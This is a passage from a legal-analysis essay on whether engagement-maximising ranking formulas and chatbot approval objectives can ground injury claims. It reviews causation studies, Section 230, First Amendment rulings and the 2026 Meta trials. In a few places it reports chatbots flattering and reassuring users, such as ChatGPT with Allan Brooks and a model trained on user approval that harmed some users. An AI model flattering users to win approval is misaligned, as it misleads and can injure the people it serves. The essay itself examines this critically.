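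Meta ran a similar experiment called Project Mercury, which Reuters described in November 2025 from a brief by lawyers for school districts. According to the brief, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in 2020 reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The brief alleges that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative", while a researcher there wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed.

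The worry about media coverage is reasonable, because people know when they have quit Facebook, and someone who has read that it causes misery may expect to feel better. The published trials have the same weakness. Project Mercury may therefore be more useful as evidence of what Meta knew about a possible risk than as a measurement of that risk.

Trials of chatbots are newer and shorter. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. They varied whether it used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount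 of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or, as a control, to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant effect on social health. But ten minutes a day adds up to only 3.5 hours over three weeks, while Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with a chatbot in the same length of time.

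Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a design choice. In the trials reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users, who numbered about 3,500. A month of use did not clearly improve mental or social health, and some users showed signs of growing attachment. Because the researchers altered the behaviour of a finished model, the result can support a claim that a model's behaviour caused injury, but not that its training objective caused the behaviour. None of these chatbot trials compared a model trained for approval with an otherwise identical model trained for something else.

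### The sceptics' case

In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health* (Ferguson, 2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. If quitting social media produces little or no improvement in trials where people know they have quit, the true effect may be even smaller.

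Rising teenage distress has many possible explanations besides social media. The New Mexico judgment quotes the National Academies' list, which includes gun violence, poverty, isolation and parents' attitudes. Almost all teenagers have used social media, whether or not they are troubled, so a plaintiff's use of Instagram is very weak evidence of why she is ill. A teenager may spend all night on her phone because of violence at home. Her heavy use would then be a sign of the injury, and removing the app might take away her only comfort.

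Experts also disagree about whether to call social media use an addiction. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks the word may fit a small number of people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not the vast majority of users. She says other researchers point out that many heavy users show no real impairment unless they had earlier problems.

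These arguments are strong against the claim that social media severely harms the typical teenager. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for New Mexico, reads the evidence differently. She says most studies that follow teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression. Still, nothing in the trials comes close to a doubled risk for ordinary users. The arguments are weaker against a plaintiff who says she belongs to Nesi's small group. Nesi thinks that reserving the word "addiction" for such people strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable.

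Having earlier problems doesn't bar that plaintiff's claim either. Biedscheid drew on the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which a defendant is responsible for the full harm to an unusually fragile person, even if a healthier person would have suffered less. The rule applies only after the plaintiff has proved that the defendant's conduct harmed her.

### Harm among the heaviest users

Lubin describes a 2017 email from the New Mexico trial in which Adam Mosseri, now head of Instagram, remarked that 1.3% of people in the US spending 30 or more hours a week on the app "sounds like a lot". Between 2020 and 2024, the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram. These figures measure time rather than harm, but they show how unusual a plaintiff's exposure can be.

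Suppose an app triples the risk of an illness for the heaviest 5% of its users and does nothing to anyone else.

| Group | Users | Ill without the app's effect | Ill with it | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest 5% | 500 | 50 | 150 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 950 | 950 | 0% |
| All users | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 9% |

A study of all 10,000 would find a relative risk of only 1.1. But if a heavy user became ill, there would be a 67% chance that the app caused her illness, while for a light user there would be no chance. Separating the same evidence by dose would therefore support a heavy user's claim and defeat a light user's.

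A plaintiff can't assume that the risk rises this steeply. In New Mexico, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. That is a relative risk of 1.36, well below 3, though an hourly user may spend far less time on the app than someone in the top 1%. She needs a study of people like her, ideally one that compares ranking formulas. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, trained on simulated users' reactions, harmed only the 2% who rewarded it for doing so, which shows why an objective might concentrate harm in this way.

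### Which experts jurors may hear

Judges decide whether an expert's method is sound enough for a jury to hear the testimony, and in the social media cases they have mostly allowed it. Kuhl let all but one of the plaintiffs' eleven general causation experts testify, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). One of them, Gary Goldfield, had applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal, such as whether exposure came before illness and whether more exposure brings more illness. The companies objected that he had combined many illnesses and all the platforms. Kuhl ruled that this was a criticism of his conclusions, not his method.

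She also reasoned that studies finding harm regardless of what content people viewed tend to point to the platforms' universal design features. That inference isn't enough to support a claim about an objective, because studies of total use can't separate the effects of the ranking formula from those of the rest of the app.

Federal rulings in 2026 were similar. In February the judge in the federal litigation refused to exclude six experts on the costs to school districts (Eslinger, 2026, *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*). In March she excluded some opinions of the companies' experts (Daily Journal, 2026, *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial*). Her rulings help only a little here, because she had already held that the plaintiffs could not base liability on algorithms that promote addictive engagement.

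*The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), by the defence firm Hollingsworth LLP, argues that the federal court left too much to the jury, because a 2023 amendment to the federal rule on experts requires judges to settle questions of reliability themselves. Other judges have been stricter. In March 2026 the judge in litigation over toxic metals in baby food excluded some general causation opinions (Mealey's, *Causation Experts Limited In MDL Alleging Toxins In Baby Food*, 2026). A judge that strict could also exclude expert opinions on training objectives, because far fewer health studies cover training objectives than cover social media use in general.

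Companies can also argue that something else caused the injury. In April 2026, Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes, such as sexual assault, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

### Connecting one person to the objective

K.G.M.'s case shows that a plaintiff may reach a jury with little evidence and without anyone calculating a probability. Kuhl let her claim against Snap go forward on evidence that she had used Snapchat and that an expert, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, thought its features could cause injuries like hers. K.G.M. had also testified about how particular features affected her, for example that endless scrolling on TikTok interfered with her sleep.

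At trial, her usage records helped both sides. Claims Journal's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026) reports that since 2020 she had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube, including about four minutes of videos suggested by autoplay and just over one minute of Shorts, the site's endlessly scrolling videos. The Republic reports that she once spent more than 16 hours on Instagram in a day. An average over five years can hide a few months of heavy use, so an expert should compare her use with her symptoms week by week.

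The clinicians who had treated her were less certain than Bagot. Victoria Burke, who saw her in 2019, called social media a contributing factor, according to Malay Mail's *Therapist tells court teen’s social media use was ‘contributing factor’* (2026). Meta's lawyer went through Burke's notes for about three hours, pointing to bullying, school stress and family trouble. Another clinician, Suberman, said social media played some part but was not most of the problem, according to California Insider's *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial*. Something that played only "some part" can still be a substantial factor.

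Fortune (2026) reported that no doctor had diagnosed K.G.M. with a social media addiction. She testified that she had never raised the subject because she expected to be told to leave the platforms. The absence of social media from old medical notes is weak evidence against a plaintiff, because a therapist may never have asked about it. Notes that do mention an app, and were made before anyone thought of suing, are more persuasive than the opinion of a retained expert, who meets the patient late and knows what the case requires.

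To blame the objective, the lawyers for the 15-year-old with the eating disorder would need more evidence than K.G.M. did. The 15-year-old's logs should show whether the dieting videos came from the ranking or from her own searches, and whether they came before her first symptoms. Re-ranking her sessions with the rejected formula would give an estimate of how many of those videos she would not have seen. If the company changed its formula during those eight months, her doctors' notes might show whether she got better or worse afterwards. If she improved when she stopped using the app, that would be evidence that the app harmed her, but not necessarily that the formula did.

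Such evidence can change the odds a lot. If group studies give a 26% chance that social media caused a girl's depression, and her records are three times as likely if it was the cause as if it was not, the chance rises to about 51%. If the choice of formula explains only 7% of cases, raising the chance above 50% would take records that are more than 12 times as likely if the formula was the cause as if it was not.

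## Free speech and platform immunity defences

The 15-year-old with the eating disorder could prove that a ranking formula made her ill and still lose, because American law gives the company two defences that apply even if the formula was unsafe. Section 230 bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of other people's posts. The First Amendment limits the government's power to penalise expression, including through court-awarded damages. Both defences are strongest against complaints about particular posts, so lawyers for injured users complain about design instead. A training objective is a hard case because it is a design choice, but its main effect in a feed is to select posts.

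### Where the duty comes from

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 after two rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) recounts both rulings. In 1991, a federal judge held that CompuServe, which exercised little control over what it carried, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. In 1995, a New York judge treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory comments because it had removed other offensive ones. Section 230 lets a company remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest.

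The Section 230 defence has three conditions: the company provides an online service, the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else provided the information. Most disputes concern the second condition. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, focused on the duty that the company allegedly broke. Section 230 bars the claim if that duty comes from publishing or would require the company to monitor users' posts.

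A duty not to repeat a libel comes from publishing, but the duty to design a reasonably safe product also applies to companies that publish nothing, such as ladder makers. What the design duty requires depends on the alternative design the plaintiff proposes. If the 15-year-old's lawyers propose a formula that subtracts points for dieting videos, the company would have to examine what each video shows. Her lawyers would be wise to propose the formula the company's engineers tested instead, because it predicts regret and needs no rule about dieting.

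### Rulings that let design claims through

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), young people had died in a high-speed crash while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The Ninth Circuit let their parents sue because Snap had made the filter and could have designed a safer product without altering anyone's messages. But the judges added that the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing users their friends' videos of dangerous driving. A ranking formula is hard to place between the two because the company wrote it, but much of its harm comes through other people's videos.

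In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok after it recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died imitating it. The Third Circuit reasoned that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's speech, and that TikTok's recommendations were its own expressive activity. On that view, the mother could base her claim on the recommendation itself.

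*Nazario v. ByteDance Ltd* (2025), a ruling by the New York Supreme Court (a trial court), involved a more direct challenge to the objective. Zackery Nazario, aged 15, died in 2023 while riding on top of a subway train. His mother alleges that TikTok and Instagram were built to optimise for "retention" and "time spent". Judge Paul Goetz accepted that courts had protected algorithms that respond neutrally to what users do. He let her claims proceed because she alleged that the apps had sent her son dangerous challenges based on his age, when he had shown no interest in them. Without that alleged targeting, an engagement objective might not have been enough.

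In November 2025 the Nevada Supreme Court held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the state's claims against TikTok, at least as the state had pleaded them. One claim concerned TikTok's own statements and the other its allegedly harmful design features. The court later ruled against Snap too. Eric Goldman, a law professor who usually favors a broad reading of Section 230, objects in *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings* that the court refused to apply the statute feature by feature, as the California judges had done. His objection matters to plaintiffs as well. If a court lets a claim about a whole bundle of features proceed, its ruling doesn't settle whether a claim about the ranking formula alone would survive.

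The Massachusetts court gave the fullest reasoning on the plaintiffs' side. Meta argued that Section 230 covers any claim that implicates a publisher's choices about what to show, to whom and for how long. The court answered that Congress had defamation law in mind, under which a publisher is liable because of what the material says. The court concluded that Section 230 applies only to claims that attack both the spreading of information and its content. It let the state's claims proceed because they attacked notifications, infinite scroll, autoplay, disappearing posts and rewards delivered at unpredictable intervals.

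Goldman writes in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and perhaps eliminates it. That seems too strong, because the court distinguished nearly all the decisions Meta relied on, including some about recommendation algorithms, on the ground that content caused the harm in those cases. A company could likewise argue that content caused the harm if dieting videos made a girl ill.

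### Rulings that treat ranking as publishing

*M.P. v. Meta* (2025) arose from the murder of nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. A victim's daughter alleged that Facebook's algorithm was designed to maximise engagement and had radicalised the gunman as a result. The Fourth Circuit compared the algorithm to newspaper editors choosing what goes on the front page, and held that Section 230 barred her claim. The court reasoned that she could not show the algorithm was unreasonably dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another.

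That reasoning is a serious problem for the claim that an objective is defective. An engagement formula can favour some types of post even if it takes no account of what they say, as the invented angry post and holiday photo showed. The plaintiff's best evidence that the formula is dangerous is therefore also evidence that her claim depends on content.

In *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the New York Appellate Division followed *M.P.* by three votes to two. A teenager had murdered ten people at a grocery store in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, and survivors and victims' relatives blamed platforms that had recommended racist material to him. The majority thought *Anderson* would destroy Section 230, because if recommending a post made it the company's own speech, the company would be liable for every libel it recommended.

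This is a good objection to *Anderson* but a much weaker one to the Massachusetts approach. A libel claim always depends on what the post says, so Section 230 would still bar it under that approach. The *Patterson* majority also noted that the addiction cases involve psychological harm to users, whereas the Buffalo gunman harmed other people. A court could therefore accept *Patterson* and still let some injured users sue.

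The dissenting judges pointed to complaints about autoplay, notifications at night and weak parental controls, which the companies could fix without reviewing any posts. They conceded that the complaints about autoplay and endless feeds at least touched on other people's content, but argued that an algorithm that pushes different content to each user helps create or develop information, and that Section 230 does not protect doing so.

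| Ruling | Does Section 230 bar the claim? | Does the First Amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| *Anderson*, Third Circuit, 2024 | No | TikTok did not raise it |
| *M.P.*, Fourth Circuit, 2025 | Yes | Not decided |
| *Nazario*, New York trial court, June 2025 | Not on the complaint alone | Left until after disclosure of evidence |
| *Patterson*, New York appeals court, July 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| *TikTok*, Nevada Supreme Court, November 2025 | Not as pleaded | Not as pleaded |
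| *Commonwealth v. Meta*, Massachusetts, April 2026 | Not at this stage | Not before the court |

Several of these answers may change. *Nazario* is now weak authority because Goetz relied partly on the trial judge's ruling in *Patterson*, which the appeals court reversed four weeks after *Nazario*. *Patterson* has gone to New York's highest court, where the Knight Institute (2026) filed a brief on 31 July. The US Supreme Court declined to review *M.P.*, but in August Meta asked it to review a Nevada decision that applied the *TikTok* ruling to Facebook, Instagram and Messenger (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

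### Judge Kuhl's line between features and content

Judge Kuhl's rulings in the California cases are the most detailed attempt to separate content from design. In September 2025 she ruled that a company can't be liable in negligence for allowing certain content on its platform, but may be liable for harm from "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of the platform (*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2025). She applied this rule to K.G.M.'s case on 5 November in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *P.F. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

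Meta argued that K.G.M. was hurt by the content she watched, and that infinite scroll had merely led her to watch it. Kuhl answered that a feature can itself cause harm, even if it does so by impelling someone to keep consuming harmful content. Meta did not dispute that K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her. Kuhl also refused to grant immunity just because the injury would not have happened without other people's posts. K.G.M. had said that she used Instagram rather than Facebook because she liked its content, but Kuhl thought this did not settle why she stayed on Instagram.

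On the First Amendment, Kuhl distinguished the features from a publisher's choice of what to include in a compilation. She wrote that the alleged harm came from how the features affected users "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". Snap cited a Ninth Circuit decision that struck down a California rule on displaying the number of likes. Kuhl replied that the plaintiffs were instead blaming notifications that allegedly manipulated how long they spent on the app.

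Judge Kuhl left jurors to decide whether features or content had caused the injury, and the companies could still blame content. The Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025) reports that she had also refused, a week earlier, to strike out their immunity and free-speech defences. After the verdict for K.G.M., she rejected the Section 230 argument again and denied a new trial on 9 June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

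A training objective doesn't fit neatly on either side of her line. A weight on return visits looks like a feature because it applies to every video regardless of content. But using that weight to rank videos means choosing a compilation. Meta asked Kuhl to rule that the plaintiff could not recover for harm from recommended content, and Google asked for a similar ruling on its curated feeds. She refused both requests because California procedure allows such a ruling only if it disposes of an entire claim, so the status of ranking remained open in her court. The judge in the federal litigation had already decided that question largely in the companies' favour.

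### If the ranking is the company's own speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws on content moderation, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that selecting and arranging other people's speech is expressive activity. The Third Circuit drew on this in *Anderson*. A company can claim First Amendment protection by arguing that its feed expresses its own judgment, but under *Anderson* it would then lose Section 230 immunity for that feed.

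The *Patterson* majority called the position "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" in the companies' favour. It reasoned that Section 230 protects ranking if ranking is publishing other people's speech, and the First Amendment protects it if it is the company's own speech. The judges thought both protections applied and that a company would always have at least one. In its *Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), Meta called Nevada's opposite conclusion "extreme".

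Nevada's conclusion is at least coherent. A claim can avoid Section 230 because it doesn't rest on other people's speech, and avoid the First Amendment because the design choice expressed nothing. The *Patterson* majority was also too quick to treat expressive ranking as protected. People can be liable for some of their own speech, including defamation and fraud, so a court that considers ranking expressive still has to ask whether the law can impose liability for it.

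Kagan's opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without independent standards for content. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether an algorithm that just shows people what it predicts they will like expresses anything. A pure engagement objective nearly fits that description. The *Patterson* majority nevertheless held that the exception did not apply, because the plaintiffs said the companies had chosen material to maximise the gunman's engagement. This reasoning is hard to follow, since companies usually maximise engagement by predicting it from how users act.

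Few real feeds rank posts by engagement alone, because companies also demote or remove posts that break their rules. A court might treat those rules, but not the engagement weights, as expression. It would then need evidence about how the particular system works.

The Ninth Circuit reached a similar view in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), which concerned a California law restricting personalised feeds for minors. The court refused a trade association's request to block the feed restrictions, because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on its details and differs between companies. It blocked the rule about like counts, which it considered a regulation of what platforms say. In an injury case, a company's code and reward records could therefore help show both what the system maximised and whether anyone was expressing anything by it.

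A feed's design can strengthen one of these defences while weakening the other. The more a feed relies on users' behaviour alone, the better the company's Section 230 argument under cases like those Goetz described, which protect companies from liability when neutral algorithms recommend other people's posts. But that neutrality weakens the company's claim that the feed is its own speech. A company that deliberately keeps harmful videos away from teenagers has a stronger First Amendment defence but, under *Anderson*, a weaker Section 230 defence.

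Claims that target a platform's features can still face a First Amendment defence. Meta cites a June 2026 opinion by Judge Eric Clay of the Sixth Circuit in *NetChoice v. Yost*, which treated a decision to send push notifications as an editorial choice that calls for First Amendment scrutiny.

### Would harmless posts have hurt anyone?

In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), founder Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted or sue, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. He concludes that these features matter only because of the content they deliver. He quotes Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory" because social media consists of other people's content and choices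 about how to present it.

A video of paint drying is a poor test because it is boring as well as harmless. The *Patterson* majority used a better example when it said nobody could plausibly claim that the gunman would have committed murder if he had been addicted to cat videos. That is surely right about murder, but a teenager who watches cat videos until three in the morning loses as much sleep as one who watches anything else.

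So the answer depends on the injury. The figures below are invented, and show how many of 100 heavy users would suffer each one.

| Injury | Existing formula, usual posts | Different formula, usual posts | Existing formula, harmless but absorbing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious loss of sleep | 30 | 24 | 29 |
| Eating disorder | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Replacing the posts barely affects sleep, so content is a poor explanation for that injury. For eating disorders, replacing the posts and replacing the formula each prevent two cases. Masnick's experiment, which changes the posts and keeps the formula, correctly shows that the posts matter, but ruling out the formula would require changing it while keeping the posts. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Litigation Shield Under Fire in Massachusetts Court* quotes a remark at the hearing that makes the plaintiffs' point, that the system will show people Thomas Paine's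 *Common Sense* "or nonsense", as long as they look.

The objection fails as an argument about causation for some injuries and is incomplete for others, but it can still succeed as an argument about Section 230. Under *M.P.*, the 15-year-old would probably lose even if she clearly proved that another formula would have kept her well, because her proof concerns dieting videos. Her lawyers could try to argue that the formula hurt her by consuming her time, whatever she watched. That theory would best avoid Section 230, but it would have the weakest evidence, because in the company's experiment the second formula barely reduced teenagers' total viewing and its large effect was on dieting videos.

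Masnick worries more broadly about the effect on other online services. Search engines rank results, email services filter spam and small forums sort posts by date, and a lawyer could call any of these a design choice. Most such claims would fail for lack of a defect or an injury. But a forum run by volunteers may not be able to afford the legal fees even in a case it would win, and even the Massachusetts court accepted that Section 230 is meant to protect companies from lawsuits as well as damages. Requiring plaintiffs to identify a particular objective and a tested alternative at the start of a case would help small forums, but it would also defeat claims by people whose evidence is still in the company's files.

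### Chatbots

Section 230 gives chatbot companies much less help, because the company's own model writes the replies. The statute does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information at issue. In Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026), the lawyer Justin Daniels and the consultant Jodi Daniels conclude that the neutral-host defence is "likely unavailable" for generative AI. A company might still use Section 230 when its chatbot quotes a website, but it would have more trouble with Allan Brooks's conversations. Brooks supplied the mathematical ideas, but his complaint is about the reassurance, which came from ChatGPT.

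Someone suing a chatbot company therefore has less need to avoid discussing content. The plaintiff can focus on the harmful replies and use the approval objective to explain why the model kept producing them.

The First Amendment may matter more, because Kuhl's distinction is of little use here. A complaint that a chatbot flatters people is about what it says, so the harm can't be described "regardless of the nature" of the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but that did not settle the question for other courts.

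A company could argue that its model's replies are the company's own expression. That argument would be harder for OpenAI to make about its April 2025 update, because its Model Spec told the model not to be sycophantic. A reward based on users' clicks also resembles the feeds that Kagan declined to rule on, because it trains the model to give people whatever they appear to want.

The company's better argument is that users have a right to receive information, which doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to send a message. A book that told every reader he was a genius would be protected, and the judges in the mushroom case were reluctant to hold publishers liable for the ideas in their books. The plaintiff would reply that a book can't detect which readers believe it, and that a company can stop rewarding flattery without banning any idea. A court could accept that reply and still worry about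 basing damages on how often a machine agrees with people, because a later plaintiff may sue over the political views in its output.

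## What the trials over Facebook, Instagram and YouTube established

Three cases tested these arguments in 2026. K.G.M. sued Meta and Google in Los Angeles over her injuries, New Mexico sued Meta over harm to the state's children, and 29 states sued Meta in a federal court in Oakland. Meta lost the first two and settled the third for up to $17.1 billion. In all three, the plaintiffs said Meta had built its apps to hold young people's attention, but no court ordered it to change what its ranking maximises.

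### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the verdict, blamed Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok for her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March the jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, according to Tech Brew's *What will social media look like in the future?* (2026). Jurors put 70% of the liability on Meta and 30% on Google. Half of the $6 million in damages was compensatory and half was punitive.

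Because Judge Kuhl had dismissed the product claims, the jurors never decided whether Instagram or YouTube was a defective product. They considered negligence and negligent failure to warn, and a failure-to-warn claim doesn't require an alternative design. K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service, but her expert said that warnings should have been large and prominent. Her mother testified that she would never have given K.G.M. a phone if she had known the dangers, according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). Jurors could accept all of this without considering how either company ranked posts.

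Kuhl repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content. This restricts a claim about an objective more than a claim about autoplay, because much of an engagement objective's effect comes from which posts it selects for people to see. Jurors who must ignore the posts can still consider whether a ranking kept someone scrolling, but they can consider little else about it. The same instruction would badly weaken the case of the 15-year-old with the eating disorder, since her best evidence is that another formula would have shown her fewer dieting videos.

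Kuhl's ruling before the trial left open whether K.G.M. could recover for harm from recommended content, so the verdict is poor authority for the claim that a company can be negligent in choosing a ranking formula. Tech Brew overstates that ruling by including algorithmic recommendations, along with infinite scroll and autoplay, among the design features she let the case target.

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of any content on the platform (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers quote more of the ruling in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Kuhl wrote that Meta had never adequately warned of the harm its design features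 posed to minors. She upheld the punitive damages against Meta because of evidence that it had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' safety. She also cited evidence that Google's YouTube had put profits ahead of concerns about minors' safety.

The finding that the platforms harmed K.G.M. therefore rested on their features, and the punitive half of the award rested on the companies' state of mind. The pursuit of engagement mattered mainly as a motive. According to the Los Angeles County Superior Court, Kuhl described the issue in October 2023 as whether a company may maximise its own benefit and advertising revenue at the expense of minors' health. That question concerns a business aim rather than a training objective.

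Both companies appealed in July, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Meta says the plaintiffs' theory is an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. The case was a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth, but its verdict doesn't bind other juries. Sunil counts more than 3,300 such suits in California's state court and about 2,400 in the federal litigation.

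### New Mexico's $375 million verdict

New Mexico's case against Meta had two phases. In the first, from February to March 2026, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting or failing to disclose the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. They estimated 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024.

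This verdict was about what Meta had told people. The jurors heard expert evidence about ranking, but they didn't have to decide whether the ranking was unsafe or whether a better formula existed. If Meta had described the risks candidly, it might have owed nothing under this law, even without changing its apps.

### The nuisance judgment and the objective

The second phase, in May, had no jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as the right to reasonably clean air. Judge Biedscheid agreed on 6 August and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The judge cut the 15-year plan proposed by the state's expert to five years, and reduced the amount further because other companies had contributed to the harm.

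Nuisance law fits a claim about a training objective in some ways. The state didn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design or explain why any particular child was ill, and Biedscheid said he would have expected widespread harm even without Ward's estimates. His findings about a training objective were also more direct than those in either of the other cases.

Those findings rest largely on the testimony of Arvind Narayanan, whom the court accepted as an expert on social media algorithms. He testified that developers set the algorithms' goals. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta uses engagement-maximising algorithms for all users, including teenagers. It quoted an internal Meta presentation from June 2023: "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." The "terms" are presumably parts of the ranking score. The presentation is good evidence of what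 Meta was maximising, though the judgment doesn't give the terms' weights.

Narayanan also testified that an algorithm gets better at whatever the company optimises it for, and "right now it's getting better at showing engaging content." He said Meta could instead optimise for educational goals or build safety and well-being more closely into the objective. It could ask people more often what they value and rely less on signals of impulse. It could also measure value over the long run, whereas he had found that Meta commonly ran very short experiments.

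His testimony establishes that the objective was a choice, which matters for fault. It is weaker evidence of an alternative design, because none of his suggestions is a specific formula and the judgment cites no test of how any of them would affect teenagers' sleep or mood. New Mexico's findings contain nothing comparable to the second formula and real-user results that the engineers had in the hypothetical case.

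The most specific evidence that the objective affected the system's behaviour concerned recommendations of people. Biedscheid found that Meta's algorithms recommended vulnerable children's accounts to sexual predators, and predators' accounts to vulnerable children, when they predicted that this would produce engagement. In June 2019, Meta's staff reported that 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote that People You May Know, a feature that suggests contacts, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, including an interest in little girls.

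This is what we would expect from an engagement objective, since a high predicted chance of engagement counts the same whether the user is a hobbyist or a predator. But the figures don't show how many teenagers a system with a different objective would have recommended. Even a feature that ranked suggested contacts only by the number of mutual friends might make some dangerous suggestions.

Biedscheid came closest to blaming the objective itself when he explained why he considered Facebook and Instagram a nuisance. He wrote that their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this harms teenagers. Elsewhere he was less exact, moving from Narayanan's account of the algorithm to a finding that Meta had "implemented platform features that were designed to optimize engagement" and that these features were harmful. When he explained why harm was highly probable, his examples were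 features that quantify popularity and encourage use at all hours.

He seems to have adopted the vocabulary of the US Surgeon General, whose 2023 advisory lists recommendation algorithms among engagement-maximising features, along with notifications, autoplay, infinite scroll and likes. The judgment therefore covers the ranking objective but doesn't separate its effects from those of the other features. If an appeal court decided that Section 230 protects the ranking, it could still uphold much of the judgment based on the other features.

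Meta also owns WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging service that recommends neither posts nor people, so it offers a rough comparison with Facebook and Instagram. Biedscheid found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance, even though a psychiatrist had testified that predators use it to target children. He thought the risks of contact came mainly from the recommendations on Facebook and Instagram.

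The comparison with WhatsApp supports blaming recommendations, but WhatsApp differs from Instagram in many other ways, so having fewer recommendations is only one possible reason it might do less harm. The comparison also doesn't show whether Instagram would be safe if it made recommendations for a different purpose.

Meta's knowledge mattered as well. The state's nuisance statute requires a defendant to have acted knowingly, and Biedscheid relied on several internal documents:

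- A 2018 report described autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and count updates as "addictive-like".
- A May 2020 presentation on teenagers said that their attraction to novelty and reward made them very vulnerable. It also linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.
- An August 2022 presentation said that 18.3% of the teenagers using Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

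He also treated the 75,000 violations the jury found as evidence that Meta had acted unreasonably. The judgment therefore rests on what Meta knew and on its general pursuit of engagement, of which the ranking objective is one part.

### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Meta had compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air. It argued that a court could make the owner stop the emissions but shouldn't close the factory or obstruct production. Biedscheid used the same comparison to decide what he could order.

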